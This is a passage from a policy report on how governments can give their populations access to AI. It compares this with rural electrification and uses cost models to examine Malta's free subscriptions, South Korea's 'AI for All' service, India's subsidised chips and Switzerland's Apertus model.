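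But the cheaper version catches up as prices fall. If they fall 13-fold a year, someone who can spend only a tenth as much as a richer user gets the same ability about eleven months later. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall fastest just after a new ability appears, in which case the wait could be about six months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best freely downloadable models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. Most people in the world cannot afford such a card, but one machine could serve a school.

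A year's delay in getting the best model matters more for some uses than for others. An AI tutor that explains fractions well will still explain them well after a better model comes out. But when two people compete for a job or face each other in court, the one with the stronger AI may win, however good the other's is. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who can pay "borrow" abilities that others spent years acquiring. Equal access would make such contests fairer but would not necessarily produce more of anything. This is a stronger reason to give public lawyers good AI than to buy the best model for everyone.

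Markets will therefore probably provide useful AI, some months behind the best, to most people with a phone and a data plan. They are much less likely to provide it soon to people who have no internet connection or whose language the models handle badly.

### Causes that a government can remove

American power companies neglected farms mainly because of the fixed cost of building a line to them. Training an AI model also has a large fixed cost, but a company that has paid it can serve another village without building anything there, provided the village has a network. The barriers are mostly the things people need before they can use AI, such as that network.

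Microsoft attributes the gap in AI use between the Global North and South to unequal access to electricity, the internet and digital skills. In its figures, 65.7 percent of people in the South use the internet, compared with 90.1 percent in the North. Dividing AI users by internet users gives 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North. If internet use in the South rose to the North's level and the same share of its internet users used AI, 21 percent of its people would use AI instead of 15.4 percent, closing almost half the gap. This estimate is probably too high, because the next people to come online would probably be poorer than current users and so less likely to use AI. Microsoft also uses internet figures to estimate AI use, so part of the correlation between the two comes from its method.

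Language is another barrier, and companies have removed it where that was profitable. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 30.7 percent in late 2025 to 40.6 percent by mid-2026. Microsoft attributes much of Asia's recent growth in AI use to models that handle its languages better, and reports that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released a model with better Korean. South Korea has many customers who can pay. Companies have less reason to invest in a language with a million poor speakers, because few of them can pay and rivals can copy the benefit of any public recordings and texts a company pays to collect, so language data is a good candidate for public money.

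People also have to learn what to ask. In Sierra Leone, a local organisation gave teachers a chatbot that fitted the national curriculum and worked over poor internet connections. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock report that many teachers could not at first phrase questions that produced useful answers, and that only some became regular users. They add that AI systems from rich countries may suggest lessons that need digital whiteboards, which the schools do not have. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries focus on "small AI", cheap tools for particular tasks, adapted to local languages and needs.

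A free AI account is no use to a family without electricity or a data plan. In poor countries, little public money would therefore go on AI itself, and the strongest case is for spending on more of what earlier programmes provided, such as connections, equipment and training.

### Paying for every request

Once a child is vaccinated, protecting the neighbours costs nothing more, whereas an AI company pays for computing each time someone asks a question. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending rose even as the price of a given answer fell sharply, because it was training larger models and people were asking for more and harder work. A government that promised everyone unlimited use could face the same growth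 in costs.

Crowcroft and colleagues expect companies to respond to high demand by restricting free access through tiered prices and usage limits. Their demand forecast is hard to accept because it assumes that each phone with AI sends 60 requests a second at peak times, but rationing is still necessary. Free answers to simple questions waste little when each costs a fraction of a cent. If a task takes several dollars' worth of computing, however, free use will encourage people to order work they value at much less than that. A public service could make cheap requests free and limit expensive ones.

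Paying by use also avoids a problem that rural electrification had. A household that barely used its new connection still cost Kenya's utility hundreds of dollars. An unused AI account takes almost no computing, so the government loses money on it only if its contract charges by the account.

### If power lines had halved in price every three months

Suppose that in 1936 a farm could get electricity only from a device that cost $287.50, the price per customer of a typical line financed by the Rural Electrification Administration (REA). The device gives a family $4 of benefit a month and never wears out, and its price halves every three months. The price of AI falls about this fast, since a 13-fold yearly fall means halving every 3.2 months. A separate analysis, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve*, found that costs halved roughly every one to two and a half months on one programming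 test.

Every month of delay costs the family $4 in lost benefit but makes the device cheaper. The REA should wait as long as the price is falling by more than $4 a month.

| Months of waiting | Price of the device | Benefit lost by waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $287.50 | $0 | $287.50 |
| 3 | $143.75 | $12 | $155.75 |
| 6 | $71.88 | $24 | $95.88 |
| 12 | $17.97 | $48 | $65.97 |
| 18 | $4.49 | $72 | $76.49 |
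| 24 | $1.12 | $96 | $97.12 |

The best time to buy is after about a year. More generally, if the price halves every *h* months and the monthly benefit is *b*, the agency should buy once the price has fallen to about 1.44 × *h* × *b*, ignoring interest. In this example, that price is $17.31. A family that would gain $40 a month should get its device after about two months, and one that would gain more than $66 should get it immediately. The REA should therefore have started with the farms that would gain most. However, the price of a rural line fell sharply when engineers redesigned it but did not keep halving, so further delay would have saved little.

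The REA's 25-year loans would have been a poor way to buy this device. A family that borrowed $287.50 at 3 percent to buy it immediately would still owe about $280 a year later, when a neighbour could buy the same device for $18. Such loans suit a power line that lasts for decades, but an AI model can be out of date within months.

Prices may not keep falling this fast. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given ability drops by 66 percent a quarter at first but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later, or by half about every five months. At that slower rate, the REA should buy at about $31 rather than wait for $17.

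More importantly, most people rent AI rather than buy it. Suppose the family could rent the device for $12 a month, and the rent also halved every three months. The rent would fall below the $4 benefit within five months, and the REA should start paying then. It would gain nothing by waiting longer, because renting in the fifth month does not stop it from paying less in the sixth. The argument for delay does apply to chips, data centres and long contracts. If prices fell 13-fold a year, a contract that fixed today's price for a service starting in 18 months could cost almost fifty times the market price at that point.

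The argument for delay also does not apply to things AI needs that do not get cheaper at this rate, such as power lines, phone masts and trained teachers. If the REA had faced this problem, it should have rented the device on short contracts and trained its demonstrators immediately.

### Few suppliers, many of them foreign

The four large providers in Egan and colleagues' study, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, are all American. Any other country that gives its people access to these services depends on a company it cannot easily regulate. The company could raise its prices or withdraw a model that schools and clinics have built their work around, and the US government might restrict what it can sell abroad. Vaccine buyers faced a similarly small group of manufacturers, but they could still use the doses they had received if a manufacturer refused to supply more, whereas an AI service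 stops as soon as the supplier switches it off.

American electric cooperatives also depended on private power companies, but they had some leverage because the REA was willing to finance rival plants. A government today could get some of the same leverage from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It would need chips and engineers to run one, and the model would usually be somewhat less capable than the best ones.

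### Misuse and competition for work

An electric utility does not need to know what its customers do with their power, but a public AI service would have to try to block requests for help with fraud or weapons, as AI companies do. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock warn that AI-made images and phone calls in imitated voices can deceive people in remote places who have never used AI. Vaccination deserves a subsidy partly because it protects others, whereas some uses of AI harm others. A legal right to AI would therefore need exceptions, and people would need a way to appeal if the service refused a request or closed their account.

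AI may also compete with its own users, because it can do work that people sell, whereas a washing machine took over work that farm women did unpaid. In the Census Bureau survey, 4.5 percent of adults, or about 12 million people, said their household had used AI instead of hiring someone, according to USAFacts. A translator with a free account gains a useful tool but may lose clients who have the same one. Cheaper work can also increase demand for workers. American software developers were among the first to use AI heavily, yet their number grew by 8.5 percent in 2025 to about 2.2 million, according to Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools. Access to AI cannot compensate people whose wages fall, so their loss needs a separate remedy.

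### What users confide

An AI company may learn about a household's debts, illnesses and politics, while an electricity company learns how much power the household uses. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that about half of Americans expect AI to make patients' health information less secure, while about three in ten think it could improve access to care. In rural Togo, by contrast, Bjorkegren and Blumenstock report that few people worried about the government or companies seeing their data, but many worried about their neighbours finding out.

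A government that runs an AI service, or chooses the only free one, could also influence what people hear about politics. So far the opportunity is small in the United States, where 8 percent of adults had asked a chatbot for information about the 2026 elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The opportunity would grow if people came to rely on one official assistant for advice about taxes, benefits and schools.

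In Britain, taxes fund family doctors who must keep their patients' secrets, which shows that the state can pay for a confidential service. A public AI programme could likewise bar ministers from seeing users' messages, and it could also let people choose among several providers. Having several providers would make political control harder, but each additional one would be another company holding private conversations.

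## Free AI accounts for a whole population

In 2026 Malta and South Korea set out to give everyone in the country free AI. Malta hands out subscriptions to products from two American companies, OpenAI and Microsoft. South Korea gives chips and money to domestic companies, which in return must run free services built mainly on Korean models. Malta could start quickly because it chose a finished product, as a government does when it buys vaccines in bulk. South Korea wants a service that no foreign company can withdraw, but it has given its suppliers only a few months to prepare one.

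### Malta's two-hour course

The Maltese government announced its plan in October 2025 and opened the programme on 16 May 2026. Residents aged 14 and over can take a free online course of about two hours in Maltese or English, according to the Government of Malta's *Malta first in the world* (2026). Those who finish choose a year of either ChatGPT Plus, which normally costs $20 a month, or a Microsoft 365 plan that includes the Copilot assistant.

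In the first seven weeks, more than 29,000 people registered and 15,839 finished, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By 3 November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished, according to Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*. Those who had finished were roughly 5.6 percent of Malta's population of about 570,000. About 2,260 people a week finished at first, but fewer than 1,000 a week after early July. At the slower pace, it would take more than four years for half of those eligible to finish.

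The course takes a little time, which discourages people who would never use the account, and it teaches the rest something about AI before they start. But it may also discourage the people with most to learn, who are often the least comfortable with online forms and tests. The totals do not show how many of the 32,000 had used AI before. If most had, the programme has mainly moved existing users from a free plan to a better one.

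The public also cannot tell what the deal cost. The economy minister, Silvio Schembri, refused to publish the contract with OpenAI because it contains commercially sensitive information, although he offered to let one opposition member of parliament read it in confidence. A year's subscription normally costs $240, so 32,000 would cost $7.7 million, and one for each of the roughly 500,000 residents aged 14 and over would cost $120 million. Malta may have paid much less, because OpenAI has said it hopes other countries will follow. But those countries will have to negotiate without knowing what Malta paid, whereas vaccine buyers can compare the prices UNICEF has obtained.

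### When the free year ends

The first subscriptions will run out in May 2027. Neither the government nor OpenAI (2026) said at the launch what would happen then. Users could start paying, go back to a free version or switch to another company, or the government could buy them a second year.

Few are likely to pay. About one adult in 20 in Britain pays for AI, and at that rate about 1,600 of the 32,000 would keep a paid plan. The share could be higher among people who have had a year to get used to one. Most poor American households seem to have kept their broadband when the federal subsidy ended in 2024, but unlike AI users, they had no free version to go back to.

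Losing the subscription may not matter much. If the price of a given level of ability keeps falling 13-fold a year, AI that cost $20 in May 2026 will cost about $1.50 in May 2027, and companies could afford to give much of it away. Subscribers would lose the newest models but could probably still get AI nearly as capable as what they started with. Falling prices also make a one-year contract sensible.

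Individuals can change supplier fairly easily, and AI companies keep fewer than half of their paying American customers from one year to the next. Switching is harder for organisations. A school that has built its lessons around one assistant, for example, would have to rewrite them. Microsoft already supplies Copilot to Malta's public service, so it is present in both offices and homes. The government could keep some bargaining power by inviting new bids every year and requiring each supplier to let users export their saved conversations. Otherwise it may have to negotiate a renewal with companies that know tens of thousands of voters are about to lose their accounts.

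### South Korea's "AI for All"

South Korea's science ministry announced its service in July 2026 and promised that anyone could use it free and without limits. The ministry wanted to narrow the digital divide and rely less on foreign companies, which can raise prices or end a service (Koh, 2026, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*). The president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, called access to AI "a basic right" (Bahk, 2026, *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says*). In practice, that right so far consists of conditions on the companies that accept government help.

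Six groups of companies applied, and in August the ministry chose three. The telephone companies SK Telecom and KT lead one group each. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, KakaoTalk, leads the third. *전 국민 'AI 사다리' 놓였다* (김, 2026) reports that the ministry scored the final presentations out of 100, with 50 points for accessibility and plans to win users, 30 for quality, reliability and security, and 20 for helping the Korean AI industry. This scoring favoured companies that already had millions of customers.

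| Lead company | How people will reach the service | Main models | Planned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | App, phone calls and text messages | A.X K2 | Official certificates, medical appointments, calls to shops and offices for the user |
| Kakao | KakaoTalk, and phone calls through its partner LG Uplus | Kanana and K-EXAONE | Bookings, payments and applications for public services |
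| KT | App, the Daum web portal and television | Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 | Shopping and property searches, notice of benefits the user could claim |

Korean companies must have trained at least half of the models in each service themselves. Each operator must also send at least 30 percent of its use to Korean models from other companies (Nam, 2026, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*). Operators may use foreign models only for functions that Korean ones cannot perform well enough. The 30 percent rule prevents the winners from keeping all the business for their own models, but it also makes the project less attractive to join. Naver, the country's largest mobile platform company, stayed out, reportedly because it thought the tight schedule and the duty to use rivals' models would leave it with too little return (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free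 AI service for public*). Naver already offers free AI on its own platforms.

The links to public services may be the most valuable part. 최 and 윤 (2026) report in *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* that SK Telecom plans to let people obtain 83 kinds of official certificate through its assistant, and that KT plans to tell users about benefits before they ask. KT's plan could help people who have never heard of a benefit and so would not ask ChatGPT how to claim it. But a government could provide these links without subsidising a chatbot, by opening them to every company that met its security rules.

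The three services had not opened by 5 December 2026, and the ministry has set their launch for 15 December (The Korea Herald, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*, 2026). It first planned to begin trials in late September, then moved them to October. At the start of December, only people connected with the services were trying them out (송, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시*, 2026). The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expects the complete version at the end of 2027. The companies will begin mainly with chatbots and, from 2027, add more specialised agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as booking a train. Kakao had aimed for 5 million monthly users by December and 10 million by the end of 2027 (Nam, *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts*, 2026), but the launch date leaves it about two weeks to reach the first target.

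### Older and poorer Koreans

There is strong evidence that older Koreans use AI less. In the government's 2025 Internet Usage Survey, 44.5 percent of people said they had used generative AI, up from 33.3 percent a year earlier. The share was 75.3 percent for people in their twenties, 14.3 percent for those in their sixties and 4.9 percent for those aged 70 and over, according to NewsTomato's *생성형 AI 경험률 60대 14% 그쳐…KT, 은퇴자 활용 AI 교육 확대* (2026). Son reported for the news site DigitalToday that another official survey found a national share of 38.9 percent. Both surveys count anyone who has ever used AI, so the share who use it regularly must be smaller.

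DigitalToday reports that 95 percent of Koreans aged three and over use the internet, so a lack of access cannot explain most of the age gap. SK Telecom's plan to answer ordinary phone calls and text messages would address the gap better than another app would, because older people could use the service without installing anything and would only need to remember a number.

The evidence about poorer Koreans is weaker. The ministry points out that 21 million of the country's 23 million AI users rely on free versions of foreign services, which limit daily use. This shows that few users pay, but some of those 21 million could presumably afford to. *소비자 64% "생성형 AI, 답변 부정확"* (안 and 최, 2026) reports an online poll of 802 adults in October, in which 51 percent named cost as a drawback of AI, 64 percent named wrong answers, and 36 percent said they would not pay for AI in future. Free access removes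 the cost, but few people will use it if they don't trust the answers.

### How many people the chips could serve

The reported allocation of state-supplied chips changed between July and August. In July the ministry planned to choose two or three operators, and Nam reported that each would get 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips. In August it announced 512 chips for three operators. *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작* (안 and 정, 2026) reports that the top-ranked group gets 256 and the other two get 128 each. Two operators would have received 512 chips under the July plan, so the ministry added a third operator without adding any chips. It has not said which company ranked first.

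Nam estimated how many people 256 chips could serve. AI models read and write text in units called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. According to Nvidia's tests, one B200 chip can produce about 10,000 tokens a second when it runs Llama 3.3, a medium-sized model, so 256 chips can produce 2.56 million. Suppose each user asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens, or 2,000 tokens in all. Demand is uneven, so Nam assumed that it peaks at six times the daily average. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, which gives:

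daily users = (chips × 10,000 × 86,400) ÷ (tokens per user per day × 6)

At 2,000 tokens a day for each user, 256 chips would serve about 18.4 million people. But an agent that compares products, reads web pages and fills in forms could need far more tokens. At 200,000 a day for each user, the same chips would serve only about 184,000 people.

| Tokens per user per day | 128 chips | 256 chips | All 512 chips |
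|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (four short answers) | 9.2 million | 18.4 million | 36.9 million |
| 20,000 | 922,000 | 1.8 million | 3.7 million |
| 200,000 (heavy use of agents) | 92,000 | 184,000 | 369,000 |

The state's chips could therefore give each of the 23 million current AI users about six short answers a day. To give each user 200,000 tokens, the operators would need about 32,000 chips, more than 60 times as many as the state is supplying.

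The real figures could be higher or lower. SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, while the Llama model in Nvidia's test has 70 billion. Larger models usually produce text more slowly, but the speed need not fall tenfold, because many of them use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to read long documents or earlier parts of a conversation. But the ministry expects operators to add their own computing power, and better software could get more from each chip. Even so, capacity that is ample for a chatbot could be far too small for an agent, and the government wants to give every citizen an agent from 2027.

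Promising unlimited use is therefore risky. The operators could nominally keep the promise by moving people to a smaller model or a slower queue when demand is high, but heavy users would then make the service worse for everyone else. A published monthly allowance for long tasks would be fairer and easier to budget for.

### Paying for it after 2026

The government has promised to pay part of the running costs from 2027, but in August it had not published how much it would spend or how it would calculate each company's share. The calculation method determines what the companies will try to increase. If the government paid for each token, they would profit from long answers. If it paid for each registered person, they would sign people up and then have little reason to serve them well. Paying for regular users would reward a service that people return to, though the government would need to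 limit how much each user could cost.

The companies must keep essential functions free even after they have used up the state's computing power. They may charge for premium features and specialised services, so paying customers would help cover the cost of serving everyone else. American telephone companies financed rural lines in a similar way until rivals began to compete for their profitable customers. OpenAI and Google can already compete for Koreans willing to pay, and they have no duty to offer the rest unlimited use. If the Korean companies cannot earn enough from premium services, they will probably ask the government for more money or a narrower definition of essential functions.

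### Almost as good as ChatGPT

Bae told the cabinet that the service would be almost 90 percent as good as paid services from some foreign companies, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what test produced it. A model that answers 90 percent as many questions correctly might fail mainly on the difficult ones, which could be the ones people most want AI to answer. Kim Dong-hwan, head of the AI company 42Maru, said in August that Korean models were not yet good enough to compete with foreign ones.

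People who already use ChatGPT or Gemini can easily compare them with the Korean services. If the Korean ones are worse, these users will keep what they have and lose nothing. The operators will have to attract them with something else, such as convenience or links to public services. But in a survey reported in 윤 (2026), *챗GPT·제미나이에 익숙한데*, only one respondent in ten knew what "AI for All" involved.

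Quality matters more for people who have never used AI, because they may have no other service to check an answer against. A retired person who asks by phone about a medicine or a tax deadline may act on whatever answer they get. For these users, a narrower service that gives correct answers about pensions and clinics would be better than a general chatbot that is 90 percent as good as the best.

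Malta avoided this problem by buying well-known products and offering a choice between two. It gave up any influence over how those products develop, but a country of 570,000 people could hardly have built a competitor. South Korea has a much better chance of building one, and its spending could also help companies that sell AI to other customers. That is a reason to support the industry, but not a reason for Korean users to accept a weaker service. The government could instead fund domestic models directly and let the free service use whichever model worked best.

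### Data and the "data dividend"

President Lee Jae-myung gives national security as a reason for a Korean service. He cited a breach involving Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and said that South Korea should manage its own data. Keeping data in the country protects it from some foreign risks, but it does not determine what the Korean companies or the state may do with it. The services may detect users' locations, read their health records and make payments for them, so a stolen account could reveal much more than the user's past questions.

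Lee also suggested a "data dividend" that would reward people for sharing records of how they use AI, with larger rewards for heavier users. Paying people for data that improves a product is fair, but most of the money would go to people who already use AI heavily, who are mostly young. The dividend would also encourage people to send needless requests to a service with a limited number of chips. A flat payment to anyone who agreed to share their records would avoid both problems. Some poorer users might still give up their privacy because they needed the money, so the service would have to work equally well for those who declined.

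Malta's residents send their questions to OpenAI or Microsoft, as paying customers do. European privacy law covers both companies. The government has withheld the OpenAI contract, so the public can't check whether the contract adds any protection beyond that law, such as a ban on training models with the conversations of 14-year-olds.

### Malaysia's quota and India's free plans

In July 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, announced free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026). A quota keeps the cost predictable, but this one covers fewer than 2 percent of Malaysians in that age group, and young people probably use AI more than their parents do. If applicants outnumber places, the government could choose among them by lottery. Researchers could then compare winners with losers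 to find out whether a subscription improves people's work or studies. Neither Malta nor South Korea has arranged to measure this by random assignment.

In India, private companies made much larger offers without a public programme. In July 2025 the mobile operator Airtel began giving its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, a paid AI search service. In October Google and Reliance Jio, India's largest mobile operator, offered 18 months of Google's paid AI plan for free. They started with customers aged 18 to 25 on unlimited 5G plans and soon included older ones. In November OpenAI gave a free year of ChatGPT Go, its cheaper paid plan, to people in India who signed up during a promotion.

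Airtel's offer alone covered more than 600 times as many people as live in Malta, and none of them had to take a course. The companies hoped that users would pay later and that their habits and questions could help improve the products. India's government did not have to pay for the subscriptions or predict which product would be best. Several companies competed for the same users, so a person who disliked one assistant could try another.

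These offers also had limits that a public service could avoid. Jio's offer required a 5G plan, which excluded people with older phones or no phone. The companies decided who qualified and when the offers would end, so they could stop once they had enough users. It is also unclear, as with Malta's offer, what people will do when a company's free year ends.

The Indian offers weaken the case for governments to buy standard chatbot subscriptions at or near full price, at least in countries large enough for AI companies to compete for. Malta may be too small to attract such offers, and its government also got people to take a course, which the Indian companies did not attempt. Companies have less reason to run a phone line for people in their seventies, who are unlikely to become paying customers. If the South Korean government wants AI to reach them, it could pay its three operators extra for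 each regular user over 60.

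## Publicly owned AI models and computing power

Malta and South Korea rely on companies to supply their free AI. A government can also build a model itself, or pay for the chips that others need to build and run them. Switzerland has built a model called Apertus, and India subsidises chips for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Both programmes mainly serve specialists rather than the general public.

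### What "public AI" means

People use "public AI" to mean a model built with public money, computing power that a government owns or pays for, or rules that treat private AI companies as utilities. *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by the university research group Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, combines all three, defining public AI as computing infrastructure, data and models that the government provides, owns and operates, together with utility-style regulation.

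The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for such projects, bases its definition more on what a system does than on who owns it. The definition requires public access, free or at cost; public accountability, which gives the public ultimate control; and "permanent public goods", meaning lasting funding and protection against private takeover. A non-profit organisation could meet this definition. Malta's subscriptions meet neither definition, because OpenAI and Microsoft own the products and decide how they change. India's chips widen access but belong to private companies. Apertus comes closest to meeting both definitions.

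Utility regulation would not change who owns AI companies. A regulator typically sets an electric company's prices to cover its costs plus a reasonable return, and requires it to serve everyone in its territory on equal terms. Setting prices this way would work poorly for AI. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year and the regulator takes a year to approve a price, that price will be 13 times too high when it takes effect.

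A duty to treat customers equally is more promising. Many start-ups build products on models from companies that sell competing products, and those companies could charge the start-ups more or delay their access to new models. *AI Neutrality*, a 2026 paper in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, discusses this dependence. Stockholm's fibre company avoids the conflict of interest by selling no internet service of its own. An equal-treatment rule could achieve some of the same benefit without public ownership, but it would not provide AI to people who cannot pay for it.

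### Building Apertus

Two Swiss technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. Anyone may download it and use it commercially. The team also published its training data and code, whereas companies that release open-weight models usually keep their training data private. EPFL's *Apertus* says that the researchers trained the model on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,000 languages, 40 percent of it in languages other than English. They used only publicly available text, removed personal data and left out websites whose owners had objected.

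The team trained the model on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 of Nvidia's GH200 chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger version, with 70 billion parameters, took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours, using up to 4,096 chips at once. CSCS had built its systems for many kinds of science, and this was its first training run on such a scale. Preparing the training text slowed the storage shared with other researchers. When the team checked which websites had opted out, it sent so many requests that internet providers' systems flagged a possible attack.

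The cost is hard to state in money because most of the public contribution was time on Alps. Electricity for the training alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. Rental prices allow a rough estimate of the rest. In a 2025 Indian government tender, the lowest bid for an H100, a similar Nvidia chip, was ₹153 (about $1.80) an hour. At that price, 6 million hours would cost about $11 million, not counting pay for the more than 100 scientists involved. Anthropic now spends that much on computing and infrastructure in about two and a half hours.

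Apertus also took computing time that other researchers, such as climate scientists or physicists, could have used. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* puts the Swiss AI researchers' grants at 10 million chip-hours a year, roughly a tenth of what Alps can supply. Thomas Schulthess, who directs CSCS, says in Netzwoche's *Wie das CSCS und Apertus die KI-Zukunft der Schweiz sichern* (2026) that Alps has been fully booked from the start.

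### A year of Apertus

People had downloaded Apertus more than 4 million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, and more than 6 million times by late October 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*. These totals are modest compared with those of companies' models. A single small version of Meta's Llama had 6 million downloads a month in early 2026. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer may download a model repeatedly and never use it. The Apertus team knows of at least 70 outside organisations or projects that have deployed it.

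Apertus is most useful for work involving languages and confidential documents. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus, and the migration office gains most because it handles personal papers in many languages. The canton runs the system itself, so it does not have to send those papers to a commercial provider. A Basel news outlet, Bajour, uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*.

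For other tasks, better models are available. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company that uses Apertus for its clients, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. In the Apertus team's own tests, the 70-billion-parameter version did much worse than companies' open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can work with images and follows instructions better. But Liip, a Zurich agency, tested it on questions from the city's residents and found that it was still worse than commercial models at keeping to what its sources supported. Liip has not used it for a client.

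The gap exists partly because the team, on principle, leaves out data whose owners object, which makes the model weaker, and partly because the team has few users to learn from. In September 2026 the Swiss company Proton added Apertus to its AI assistant, Lumo, and users can now choose to send feedback to the researchers (Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026)). Imanol Schlag, who leads the project's technical work, says the aim is to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with the leading companies. By that standard Apertus has had some success, but more capable free assistants are available.

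### India's subsidised chips

India approved its national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with ₹104 billion (about $1.2 billion) to spend over five years. More than 40 percent of this is for computing power. The government does not own most of the chips. Companies bid to supply them at a set hourly price, and approved users apply through a website. The state pays the full cost of computing for start-ups that train large general models, and 40 percent for other work, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

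By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips. Officials advertise a price of ₹65 an hour, but bids near that price in the 2025 tender were for less powerful chips, according to the personal website veda.ng. A 40 percent subsidy would lower the price of an H100 from ₹153 an hour to about ₹92.

Much of the pool seems to have gone unused. According to an official letter reported by *The Economic Times* and cited by veda.ng, suppliers had committed 33,099 chips, of which the government had assigned 38 percent to users, and users were running 22 percent. Yet Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (October 2026) reported that Indian AI companies were struggling to get chips. Both reports can be true if the spare chips are the wrong type or the rules make them hard to use. In Singh (2026), *India's AI compute race*, a cloud consultant complains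 that leases last only seven days, which is risky for a company partway through adapting a model. The head of a research organisation at the Indian Institute of Science says that many of the chips suit running models better than training them.

Most of the official figures are counts of approvals. By August 2026 the government had chosen 20 proposals for Indian models and approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised chip-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The programme had also led to 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the allocated subsidy at ₹13.3 billion. That is enough to rent H100s for 87 million hours at the tender price, so the 9.3 million hours probably leave out the largest awards to companies building models. Neither the chip-hours nor the subsidy shows how many people use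 what the projects produce.

In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), Nishant Sahdev objects to the whole approach. Sahdev argues that computing gets cheaper without public money, while nobody else will pay to collect good data in India's many languages. Sahdev adds that chips are outdated within a few years. That is a weaker objection to India's scheme than to a state-owned supercomputer, because the suppliers bear the loss when their chips age and may sell spare capacity to other customers. Business Standard expects them to do so (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026). The argument for data is stronger, because a recording of a little-spoken language will still be useful when today's chips are obsolete.

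### How small these programmes are

Coles and colleagues note that companies and some governments have announced data centres with 100,000 chips that would need nearly a gigawatt of power. Alps has about a tenth as many chips, and India's larger pool is spread among many suppliers. The European Union has given computing time on four public supercomputers to OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions building open models. The table shows how long one 100,000-chip site at full capacity would take to match each programme's chip-hours.

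| Public programme | Chip-hours | Time at a 100,000-chip site |
|---|---|---|
| Training the larger Apertus model | 6 million | 2.5 days |
| India's 237 approved projects | 9.3 million | 3.9 days |
| OpenEuroLLM | More than 10 million | 4.2 days |
| Free public access to Apertus, September 2025 | 115,000 | 69 minutes |

The comparison is approximate because chips differ in speed. Even so, it suggests that these programmes are very unlikely to match the leading models by copying what companies do. European governments also divided their resources among separate models for separate languages, and none had enough computing power to reach the frontier.

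Public computing has worked better on narrower problems. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points to LAION, a non-profit that used public supercomputers in Germany and Italy to train models that connect text with images or sound. One of its sound models had 14 million downloads a month in January 2026, more than twice as many as the small Llama model.

### Testing the public option

A public option is a service that government provides alongside private ones, and people are free to choose between them. Supporters say it would guarantee a basic service, hold down private prices and reduce dependence on foreign companies.

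Both companies and governments can withdraw free or subsidized services. Tan and colleagues report that the Chinese company Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. In the United States, a broadband subsidy for 23 million households ran out in 2024. A public assistant would be a reliable minimum only if it had steady funding, which is why the Public AI Network includes permanence in its definition of public AI.

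A public model's effect on private prices depends on its quality. If a customer values a private assistant at $20 a month and a free public one at $8, the private company can charge up to $12 before the customer does better by switching. If the public assistant is worth only $2 to them, the company can charge $18. If another company charges $1 for an open-weight model that the customer values at $10, the customer gains $9 from that offer. That already limits the first company to $11, so the $8 public assistant lowers the price no further. Chattanooga's public network could put pressure on Comcast because its connections were at least as fast, but a public model two years behind the best private models would put little pressure on OpenAI.

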